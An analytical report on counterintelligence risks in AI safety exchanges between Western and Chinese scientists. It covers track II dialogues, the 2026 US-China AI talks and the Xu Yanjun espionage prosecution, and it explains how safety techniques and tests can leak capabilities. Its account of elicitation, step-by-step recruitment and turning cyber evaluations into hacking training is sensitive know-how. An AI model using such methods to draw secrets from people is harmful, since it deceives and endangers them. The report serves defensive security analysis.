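# Counterintelligence Risks in AI Safety Exchanges Between Western and Chinese Scientists

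## What the exchanges are and why they raise a security concern

A safety exchange is any dialogue, visit, joint paper or joint test between Western and Chinese scientists about the safety of advanced AI. The subjects range from terrorists or hackers misusing AI models to people losing control of systems more capable than they are. These exchanges raise a security concern because Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a strategic technology, and the people who understand its dangers best often know a good deal about how to build it. Their open conversations with colleagues from a rival country are an obvious starting point for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and preventing the collection of secrets by foreign intelligence services.

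Diplomats sort these contacts by who attends. Track I talks take place between governments. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some officials join them. Track II talks are between private individuals, such as professors, think-tank staff, retired ambassadors and company researchers. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 track II dialogues on the subject between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who was then a fellow at the research centre GovAI, cited the figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Several of the 12 dialogues have met more than once, and the count covers Europe as well as the United States.

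### Who attends and what they produce

The best-known dialogue among scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Senior academics dominate the meetings, and signatories of the statements include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell on the Western side and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, on the Chinese side. Each meeting ends in a short public statement. The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a statement would not help an engineer train a better model. Any leak would happen during the days of conversation behind it, which leave no public record.

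Policy dialogues involve different people. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Most participants are foreign-policy scholars and former officials, few of whom could describe how a laboratory trains a model. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, long led the Tsinghua side. Topics include human control over nuclear weapons, and the two sides have published a glossary so that each understands the other's terms.

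Chinese officials take part in track 1.5 meetings. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes one from August 2026, which covered relations in general rather than AI. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted it. The roughly 40 participants included Chinese central and local officials, academics from think tanks and universities, and American business figures. At such a meeting, officials of the ruling party hear directly what American guests say.

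Staff of the leading AI companies also attend, though less often than professors. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The presence of company staff probably matters more to a security officer than the total number of meetings, because only people who work inside a laboratory can give away what it has not published.

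Scientists also write papers together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, has Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Zhang among its authors and argues for more safety research and stronger government oversight. Writing a paper of that kind requires sharing little more than drafts, but one that reports experiments may require sharing code, data and access to models, so its authors expose more to each other long before they publish. American and Chinese scientists often write together in AI as a whole. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, they collaborated roughly four times as often in 2021 as in 2010, and more than scientists from any other pair of countries, though growth had slowed to 2.1 percent in the last year of the series. Those figures cover every branch of AI, and safety research is a small part of it.

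### The official channel

The two governments have talked about AI much less than their scientists have. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, and then formal discussion of AI risks stopped for two years, according to Concordia AI's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

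They took about four months. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. Bessent added that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not elaborate on how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Judging from China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the agenda also included trade.

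*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the Washington summit a few days later had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. China's foreign ministry spoke of a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident, and an investment-fund founder quoted in the same article wondered whether a stolen model would qualify.

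The outcome of the November exchange is less clear. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the meeting, the incident channel was still not operational and contact was largely between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit contains that agreement. The Chinese summary of the talks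 included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neither VOA nor NDTV reported a separate session of the dialogue or named a scientist or an AI company as a participant in the AI discussions.

As of late November 2026, the official channel looks like a conversation among politicians who have few algorithmic details to reveal. That could change quickly, because ministers cannot compare methods of testing models without bringing in the people who do the testing. Washington had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. Under such a scheme, engineers at American companies would routinely be in contact with their Chinese counterparts.

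Kimmel's research suggests how far the talks might go. He asked two groups of experts, veterans of official US-China dialogues and participants in current track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel recommends that governments start with easy information-sharing and work up to technical cooperation. Each step would make the talks more useful, but would also bring more sensitive knowledge into them.

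### What the West could lose

A laboratory's most valuable possession is a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but they can't be passed on in conversation because a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that makes AI training or use more effective. It is easier to pass on because it may fit into a sentence about which mixture of data worked or which expensive idea failed. Know-how transfer means passing on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable AI, and it can happen without bad faith. A researcher who explains why a safety test failed may have to explain how the laboratory trained the model, and some safety techniques also make a model more capable.

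Capability disclosure is a separate loss, in which a speaker reveals how capable a laboratory's or a country's AI is but not how it was built. An engineer who learns that a rival has succeeded at something knows that it can be done and is worth paying for, and a military planner can estimate how much time is left to prepare. Official talks may be more exposed to this than scientific ones, since some disclosure is their purpose. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Anyone who receives an honest alert about an AI incident also learns something about what the sender's systems can do.

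The remaining loss is access to people, and it may not become apparent for years. A meeting can show an intelligence collector participants' names and private addresses, what they work on, and who is unhappy at work. It also provides a natural reason to write again. An intelligence service can then approach participants, or hack their accounts and use them to reach model weights that no one could have carried out of a seminar. It may also use elicitation, which means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without the speaker noticing the purpose. A strict agenda limits what people say in the room but doesn't prevent later contact, such as a friendly message six months afterwards.

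In November 2026, Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, The Straits Times reported. The case made this worry vivid, but it did not involve safety exchanges, and a suspicion about one businesswoman is not evidence of what happens at scientific meetings.

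Kimmel describes critics in Washington who expect the Chinese side to give up very little in direct official talks. If they are right, and the same is true of unofficial meetings, Western participants would bear these losses and get little in return.

### Why others think the risk is small

Defenders of the exchanges can point to the agenda. The topics that scored highest in Kimmel's survey for combined feasibility and value were AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and the risk of nuclear war. Chinese experts have suggested similar topics. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks, shared terminology and technical exchanges on safety evaluation; Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai listed incident reporting, deepfake detection and methods of testing models, according to *China-US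 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Apart from the testing methods, little on these lists would help an engineer train a stronger model. Safety researchers also have a reason to publish their findings, since a method known to only one laboratory protects only that laboratory's users.

A second argument in defence of the exchanges is that a collector can get much of the same kind of information elsewhere. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew; China called the charge groundless, as Lim and Kok reported. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies are already extracting American know-how from the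 models themselves, on a scale that no seminar could match. The argument applies less strongly to capability disclosure. Companies advertise what a model can do on the day they release it, but a collector would still want to ask about unreleased models. Safety papers already list researchers' names and employers on the first page, but the exchanges add personal acquaintance, and the defenders' case seems weakest on this point.

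The West learns from these meetings too. Former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The argument is a good one, but it also partly supports the critics, because talks that reveal that much about China presumably reveal something about the United States.

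Avoiding the exchanges also carries risks. Xiao warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, makes the same point about autonomous AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, since it is unclear how either government would convince the other that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Kimmel accepts several of the critics' complaints about China's conduct, including distillation and poor enforcement of past commitments, but denies that they make careful cooperation on shared dangers futile. Cai does not want AI security to become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting scientific exchange and the movement of talent.

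Both camps could accept most of each other's facts. They disagree about added intelligence value, which is what a collector gains from an exchange beyond what other sources would have supplied in time to be useful. That value may vary between meetings, because an engineer who wrote part of a leading laboratory's training code can disclose details over dinner that a professor who has never seen the code cannot.

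## How a scientific invitation is used to collect information

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), was assigned to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues often tried to do so by arranging for foreign engineers to lecture in China, and Xu's job included having dinner with visiting engineers. One of them worked for GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. Xu's attempt to get the company's secrets through him ended in a criminal trial in Cincinnati, so outsiders can follow the operation almost email by email.

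Most of the detail comes from two court documents. FBI agent Bradley Hull set out the bureau's evidence in *Criminal Complaint* (2018), shortly before Xu's arrest. Judge Davis summarised the case in *United States v. Xu* (2024), when a federal appeals court reviewed the conviction. The complaint gives only the government's side, but a jury later heard the evidence and convicted Xu on every count.

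### Choosing and approaching the engineer

Xu started by choosing a technology. According to Hull, GE Aviation was the only company in the world that made jet-engine fan blades and their casings from composite materials, so only its employees had the knowledge Xu wanted. He generally looked for people with connections to China, and his other targets included an engineer at Honeywell and a project manager at Boeing. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, obtained background reports for him on people the MSS might recruit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The target doesn't see this stage, but it can still fail if the officer picks someone without the right access or a helper exposes the operation. Ji later offered to photograph aircraft carriers for the MSS while talking to an undercover FBI agent, and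 a Chicago jury convicted him in 2022.

In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialised in composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message inviting him to give a presentation at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of China's top engineering schools. The sender, Chen Feng, claimed to run the university's international exchange office. If Chen was who he said he was, security agencies would call him a non-traditional collector, meaning a student, scientist or businessperson who gathers information for a state without being an intelligence officer. Xu stayed in the background, although he wrote at least one message to Zheng and signed it with Chen's name. When he met Zheng, he used the name "Qu Hui" and had a business card from a provincial association for promoting science and technology.

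A consulting firm can provide similar cover. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a South Korean firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. The firm turned out to be a front for the Chinese military. Expert networks, which are companies that sell clients access to specialists, can hide a collector even when the network is honest, because the specialist may deal only with the network. Some of these networks sent American defence contractors' staff a list of questions to answer.

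The easiest way to stop an approach like this is for the target to tell their employer. GE trained its staff to protect confidential information and had them sign confidentiality agreements, but Zheng did not tell the company about the invitation. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes a list of warning signs for researchers, including unsolicited contact through social media, unusually lucrative offers and advice to keep a contact quiet. Of these, Zheng could have noticed only the unsolicited contact in March 2017, and many honest invitations also begin that way.

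### The lecture and the dinners

The university offered to pay Zheng's travel costs, and he combined the lecture with a visit to his family. He warned Chen that he would have to sign an agreement not to discuss his own work at GE or share its proprietary information. Chen wanted the talk to cover the design and manufacture of GE's signature material, including the latest developments in its use. Organisers often suggest topics to speakers, but Chen's topic required knowledge that only GE had. Zheng could have declined or offered a general survey of the field. Instead, he downloaded five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer before he left.

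Zheng spoke in Nanjing on 2 June 2017. His slides included details of GE engines, and one carried the company's logo. Xu had meals with him before and after the talk, and Chen gave him $3,500, which he understood to come from Xu's association. Apart perhaps from the payment, it may have looked to Zheng much like any other academic visit, and he could not see the preparation behind it. According to Davis, before visits of this kind Xu briefed Chinese aviation experts on the technology he wanted, and they then met the foreign guest during the trip. A friendly specialist's questions may therefore have been prepared in advance.

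Zheng then had second thoughts. He asked the university to delete every copy of the presentation and sent a shorter version that left out the final page and some of the images. A guest's conscience is a weak point in such an operation, but Zheng acted too late, because the hosts in Nanjing already had the full version.

Xu also worked with other MSS officers to hack or copy computers in hotel rooms while visitors were at dinner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department describes this as one of his general methods and does not link it to Zheng. The method fails if the visitor left the laptop at home or if it holds nothing worth copying. At one French company's plant in China, an insider put malware on a visiting employee's work computer, which Xu hoped to use to reach the company's network in France.

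### Requests after the visit

Once a guest has gone home, the experts who met him assess what his information is worth and what to ask for next. In messages from 2014, Xu planned something similar with material about an American company's aircraft. He would find people in China to read it, then review the seminar that a visiting expert was due to give. The scientist abroad sees only a pause in the correspondence and then a better-informed question. Reporting back leaves records, which is a drawback for the officer. After Xu's arrest, investigators found documents and messages about his intelligence work on his phones.

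Xu had told Zheng he was welcome to come back. By the time the next requests arrived, the FBI had looked into the trip, interviewed Zheng in November 2017 and secured his cooperation under an agreement not to prosecute him. The U.S. Department of Justice writes that the bureau took over the correspondence and posed as Zheng, whereas Davis describes Zheng as acting at the bureau's direction.

His requests grew gradually. In January 2018 he asked for information on "system specification, design process" and remarked that it might be inappropriate to send it directly from the company. In February he received a two-page GE document with a warning about proprietary information, but continued. He also sent a list of technical questions, which he called "domestic requirements". When told that some involved commercial secrets, he replied that they would discuss it in person. Then he asked for a directory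 of the files on Zheng's company computer, with instructions for sorting it. He received one with all the sensitive entries removed, called it "pretty good stuff" and asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe.

Asking in small steps helps the officer because the engineer never faces one large, obviously criminal request, but it also gives the engineer several chances to stop. A lecture invitation has an innocent explanation, and a follow-up question about design may have one too, but it is hard to think of one for a stranger asking what is on a company laptop.

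### Recruitment, arrest and sentence

A person who keeps supplying information is worth much more than one who supplies it on a single visit. James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told the jury that all intelligence services recruit through the same step-by-step process, and that the MSS uses expert exchanges to recruit. Xu was open about wanting a lasting arrangement, telling Zheng by phone on 28 February 2018, "We really don't need to rush to do everything in one time," because there would be other occasions if they were going to do business together. An engineer who had already taken money and passed on company files would also have found it awkward to confess to his employer.

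Xu's wish to meet Zheng in person led to his arrest. American authorities could not arrest Xu in Nanjing, but Zheng, following the FBI's instructions, said he had to be in Europe for GE that spring. Xu agreed to meet in Belgium and suggested a coffee shop where other GE employees would not notice them. Belgian police arrested him there in April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and several blank memory cards, and investigators also recovered photographs of Zheng's family and a handwritten note with questions about GE's fan blades.

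Belgium extradited Xu, making him the first Chinese government intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial. On 5 November 2021, the jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in November 2022, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024. The charges that concerned only GE were for attempts, but the judge still had to estimate the loss Xu had intended in order to set the sentence. He estimated about $50 million by assuming that a competing product would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. The probation office's estimate, based on the cost of developing an engine, was about twice as high.

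### How elicitation works

Elicitation takes place in ordinary conversation and leaves very little evidence, unlike the documents Xu asked for. NCSC describes three forms: routine personal contact; academic requests, such as asking a researcher for a paper, a peer review or a conference talk; and short-term consulting work for a real or invented company. Collectors may use personal contact to learn technical facts, but also to find out how much access someone has and whether that person might agree to spy.

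An invented example shows how this could work with an AI evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. An engineer from an American laboratory has just given a talk on testing whether models can break into computer networks. Over coffee, a visitor praises the talk and remarks that the tests must take months, since human experts have to check every result. The engineer corrects the visitor, explaining that another model does the checking and it takes a weekend. The visitor then wonders whether the tests will still be hard enough in a year. The engineer replies that they are already too easy, because the model now in training passes nearly all of them, and the conversation moves on to restaurants.

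The visitor's first remark worked because it was wrong, and people like to correct mistakes about their own subject. From the engineer's reply, the visitor learned a small piece of know-how, that a model can do the checking quickly. The second remark led to a capability disclosure, and the visitor now knows that a stronger model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. The visitor never asked for a secret, and the engineer may not remember either answer by evening. The attempt would have failed if the engineer had kept to the published results or been too bored to answer.

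Elicitation is hard to guard against because an honest colleague could have made exactly the same remarks. NCSC tells researchers to watch for acquaintances with unusual interest in their work or unusual knowledge of it, but this describes most people at a scientific meeting. Two of its other warning signs, both of which Xu showed, seem more useful: a request that goes beyond the normal business of the relationship, and a suggestion to move the conversation away from official channels.

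In the bulletin's own case, an aerospace professor in Michigan took on a Chinese student who said she came from a civilian institution but had links to a college for military officers. The professor admitted that she had pressed him for sensitive information about his work. Because he noticed the pressure, the case is better evidence of a false affiliation than of skilful conversation.

### Why a sincere scientist may still be a source

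A Chinese scientist can attend a safety exchange for genuine reasons and still become a source afterwards through a debriefing, in which an official asks who attended, what they said and perhaps who seemed unhappy at work. The scientist does not have to steal anything or deceive anyone, and may not know what the answers are for. Western colleagues will see nothing suspicious, because nothing deceptive happened at the meeting. A debriefing can still yield little, since scientists forget details and can leave things out, and an official who was not at the meeting will struggle to notice omissions. There seem to be no public figures on how often Chinese AI researchers are debriefed.

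Western officials who make this argument usually point to the PRC's *National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. On the plainest reading, a scientist must help when an officer asks. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likewise says that citizens have a duty to cooperate. NCSC (2023) is more careful, and warns that Chinese laws "may" compel the Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist.

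Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 compels. China's earlier Counterespionage Law obliged people to help stop spying against China. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an influential statement of the strong reading, Murray Scot Tanner (2017) argued that the new law obliges them to help China gather intelligence. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand support. The law also lets them detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not define "obstruct", so refusing to help might count. Tanner found no provision that entitles anyone to refuse. But he noted that the drafters had softened the text before it passed, for example by removing "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist.

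Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Bonnie Girard replied in The Diplomat (2019) that anyone who makes this defence concedes the main point, because they accept that citizens have to spy and dispute only when they may start.

Writing on the website China Law Translate in 2024, Jeremy Daum made a more detailed case for the narrow reading. He doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to make people actively help collect information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and penalties apply only to obstruction. He considers Article 11 the best guide to what "intelligence work" covers, and it concerns conduct by foreign groups or their partners that endangers China's security. An AI safety seminar would not obviously fall under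 that. But Daum also thinks people in China would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services, whatever the law requires.

His last point matters more for safety exchanges than the dispute about wording, and the dates of the Xu case support it. Xu was working with Chinese aviation experts from 2013, and Zheng gave his lecture 25 days before the legislature passed the law. The system evidently ran without Article 7 and would probably do so again. The law also cannot help a Western host tell which guest, if any, will report to the MSS, because the duty it imposes covers every Chinese citizen. NCSC itself stresses that its concern is China's government, not Chinese people.

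### Institutes tied to the MSS

Some Chinese participants in unofficial diplomacy have much closer ties to intelligence. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing foreign-policy think tank with about 400 staff, is the public face of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Accounts differ on whether CICIR is formally part of the ministry or only supplies it with analysis. Geng Huichang, its president in the early 1990s, later became minister of state security. Like other think tanks, CICIR publishes journals, trains doctoral students and takes part in track 1.5 and track II dialogues. Its researchers have also reportedly collected intelligence for the MSS on trips abroad.

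A Western participant can look up CICIR before meeting one of its scholars. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences is harder to judge. It is a large and genuine research institution, but according to the FBI it also frequently provides cover for MSS operatives. Most of its scholars are presumably not involved.

On 14 January 2026, both institutions joined nearly 30 experts at a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua University, where the topics included military uses of AI and its spread to non-state actors. In its report of the forum, Fudan University (2026) names only Chinese institutions, including China's National Defense University. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) hosted the forum. CISS also runs the long-standing dialogue with the Brookings Institution, whose twelfth round brought nearly 40 Chinese and American participants to Munich in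 February 2025, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

It is not established whether CICIR or any other institute with MSS ties has taken part in a dialogue on AI between Chinese and Western participants. CICIR joins unofficial dialogues on other subjects, so its presence would not be very surprising. But its analysts could learn what the Americans said in Munich without attending, since they already meet the Chinese organisers in China. Nothing in the account of the January forum suggests that anyone passed on what they had been told in confidence, and academics everywhere discuss conferences with colleagues afterwards.

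### Whether this has happened at an AI safety exchange

None of the cases in the Xu court documents or the NCSC bulletin took place at an AI safety exchange, but this is only weak evidence that the exchanges are free of intelligence collection. Xu's operation became public because the FBI learned of Zheng's trip within months and Xu then travelled to a country that would arrest him. A collector who stopped after the dinner, having learned only what the guest said, would have left prosecutors much less evidence.

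The early steps would be harder at an organised dialogue. Zheng travelled alone, on an invitation his employer didn't know about, to speak on a subject his hosts had picked. Participants in the larger AI dialogues usually attend with colleagues and follow an agenda both sides have agreed. The later steps would be easier, because the offer of a paid lecture would come from someone the researcher already knew rather than from a stranger on LinkedIn. The researcher might not think to mention the offer to an employer who had already approved the first trip.

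## What safety discussions can give away

Scientists who make AI safer work on the same models as those who make it more powerful, and often use the same methods. A safety technique can therefore also make a model more useful or powerful, a side effect called a capability externality. Explaining such a technique can transfer know-how.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes three ways a developer can benefit from safety discussions. The developer can use a safety technique directly to build a better model, turn a safety test into training material, or apply an insight from safety research to something else.

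### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of direct use. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, and may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, a developer asks people to compare pairs of the model's answers and uses their choices to train a second model to give each answer a score, *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

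*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of a safety technique that can make a model more useful to whoever builds it. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. It learns to refuse requests for poison-making instructions if raters mark such instructions down, and the same procedure makes it a better programmer if they mark up code that works. According to RAND, the procedure works with any set of values, including Communist Party ideology.

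Researchers published the basic method for training models with human feedback in 2017, so a collector could learn it without attending a seminar. A collector would want the details, such as how a laboratory instructs its raters or stops a model from giving poor answers that score well. Guest and Williams count techniques for improving human feedback among those that make models both safer and more capable.

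Such details have probably become more valuable. An October 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributed recent progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and to methods that improve their answers while they are in use, rather than to larger models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again credited techniques that improve a model after its initial training. RLHF is only one of these techniques, but safety researchers who shape a model's behaviour do much of their work after initial training, so they are fairly likely to know what else the laboratory does at that stage.

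### Tests as training material

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can break into computers. A typical task includes a simulated network containing a secret file, software that lets the model type commands, and a program that checks whether the model has found the file. The evaluator gives the model a hundred such tasks and counts how many it solves.

With small changes, the same package can train a model to hack. If the model solves only two tasks in a hundred, the scoring program identifies the two successful attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make those sequences of commands more likely. The next round starts with a model that is slightly better at hacking. RAND describes this kind of reuse as a possibility and names no developer that has done it. It would take little ingenuity, though, because developers now commonly teach models to reason by rewarding them when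 a program confirms that an answer is right, and a well-built hacking test already includes such a program.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that a test can help even a developer who never trains a model on it. For example, a developer with ten versions of a model can use the test to find the one that is best at hacking. Testers also look for prompts that bring out a model's best performance, because they want to know the most it can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations and greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers have since put the phrase in the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

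How much a foreign colleague gains depends on what is shared. A joint test exposes more than a talk about testing because the files it shares are ready to use, whereas someone who only hears a simulated network described still has to build one. But a conversation can still give away a prompting method, which may be as valuable as a file and short enough to explain in a sentence.

### Insights into how models work

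Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. Many hope this work will eventually provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases also inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems, which made the systems more efficient but no safer.

Guest and Williams cite Hyena, a design that Michael Poli and colleagues published in 2023. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Interpretability researchers had found that models use attention partly to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Poli's group used small memory tasks of this kind to test whether mechanisms that need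 less computation could do the same. They found one, Hyena, whose computation grows much more slowly as the text gets longer.

RAND worries about such gains because they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that face American export controls on advanced chips. Efficiency with long texts may matter more now than when Hyena appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that use extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can make the text very long.

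Insights are hard to screen for because the speaker and listener may not know which finding will matter. But Poli's group worked from published papers, and anyone can read about RLHF too. These examples are good evidence that safety research has side effects, but not that a private meeting has ever passed one on.

### How large the side effects are

Some safety techniques make a model less capable. Machine unlearning, for example, suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as how to make biological weapons. This can make models safer but also prevent some beneficial uses of the same knowledge, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research topics. A rival who got better at unlearning would not gain a stronger model from it. The data used for unlearning could still be sensitive, because someone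 has to specify what the model should forget.

Guest and Williams recommend three technical areas where they expect small externalities. Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Power aversion means training systems not to acquire money or influence that their task does not require, and this may even make them less capable. Anomaly detection finds unusual behaviour or inputs and mainly works as an alarm. Guest and Williams warn that in all three areas, a speaker who describes a particular system in detail may still reveal how capable it is.

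Researchers' intentions are a poor guide to the side effects of their work. An earlier edition of the same list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covered only work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". That criterion describes the purpose of the work, so RLHF and interpretability would both meet it, whatever their side effects.

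Another approach is to weigh how much sharing a technique would improve safety against how much it would improve capabilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle seems right but would be difficult to apply. There is no agreed unit for safety or capability, and the person proposing the exchange may have a professional interest in a favourable estimate.

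RAND's commentary raises the deeper objection that safer AI may be used more readily, just as someone with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. A Chinese organisation with more reliable AI would be more likely to use it in weapons or critical industries, even if the underlying model were no more capable. That could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put a slightly safer but still unreliable system where its failure would start a crisis. On this argument, even a safety technique that does not advance capabilities can do strategic harm.

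The objection has some force for battlefield systems, but if it applied to everything, it would imply that almost any safety improvement in China is a loss. It seems weakest for dangers that China cannot keep within its borders, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. Americans would benefit directly if Chinese developers prevented that.

### What a safeguard reveals about an unreleased model

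People can disclose a capability without explaining a technique. Guest and Williams describe several ways this could happen at an unofficial meeting. A participant may deliberately reveal a secret, believing that candour builds trust. Perhaps more often, a participant will mention a precaution and listeners will work out why a laboratory needed it. If a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, they may have that ability. A company that suddenly tightens its safeguards may believe that its models have become much more dangerous. If a group of scientists keeps bringing up AI-designed bioweapons, others may suspect that the group has seen something new.

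An invented example shows how much a listener could learn. A visitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. The visitor also believes that a laboratory with such a model would start testing for the ability with a probability of 80 percent, whereas one without it would do so with a probability of 20 percent. Now imagine 100 laboratories that look the same from outside. Twenty have the ability, and 16 of those start testing. Eighty lack it, and 16 of those start testing too. Half of the 32 laboratories that test therefore have the ability, so news of the test should raise the visitor's estimate from 20 to 50 percent. With A for the ability and T for the start of testing, the calculation is:

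P(A | T) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

If laboratories run this test on every model they build, hearing that one of them runs it leaves the estimate at 20 percent, because all 100 would test and 20 of them would have the ability. If testing depends on need, even the answer "we haven't started" would lower the estimate to about 6 percent, because only four of the 68 laboratories that do not test have the ability.

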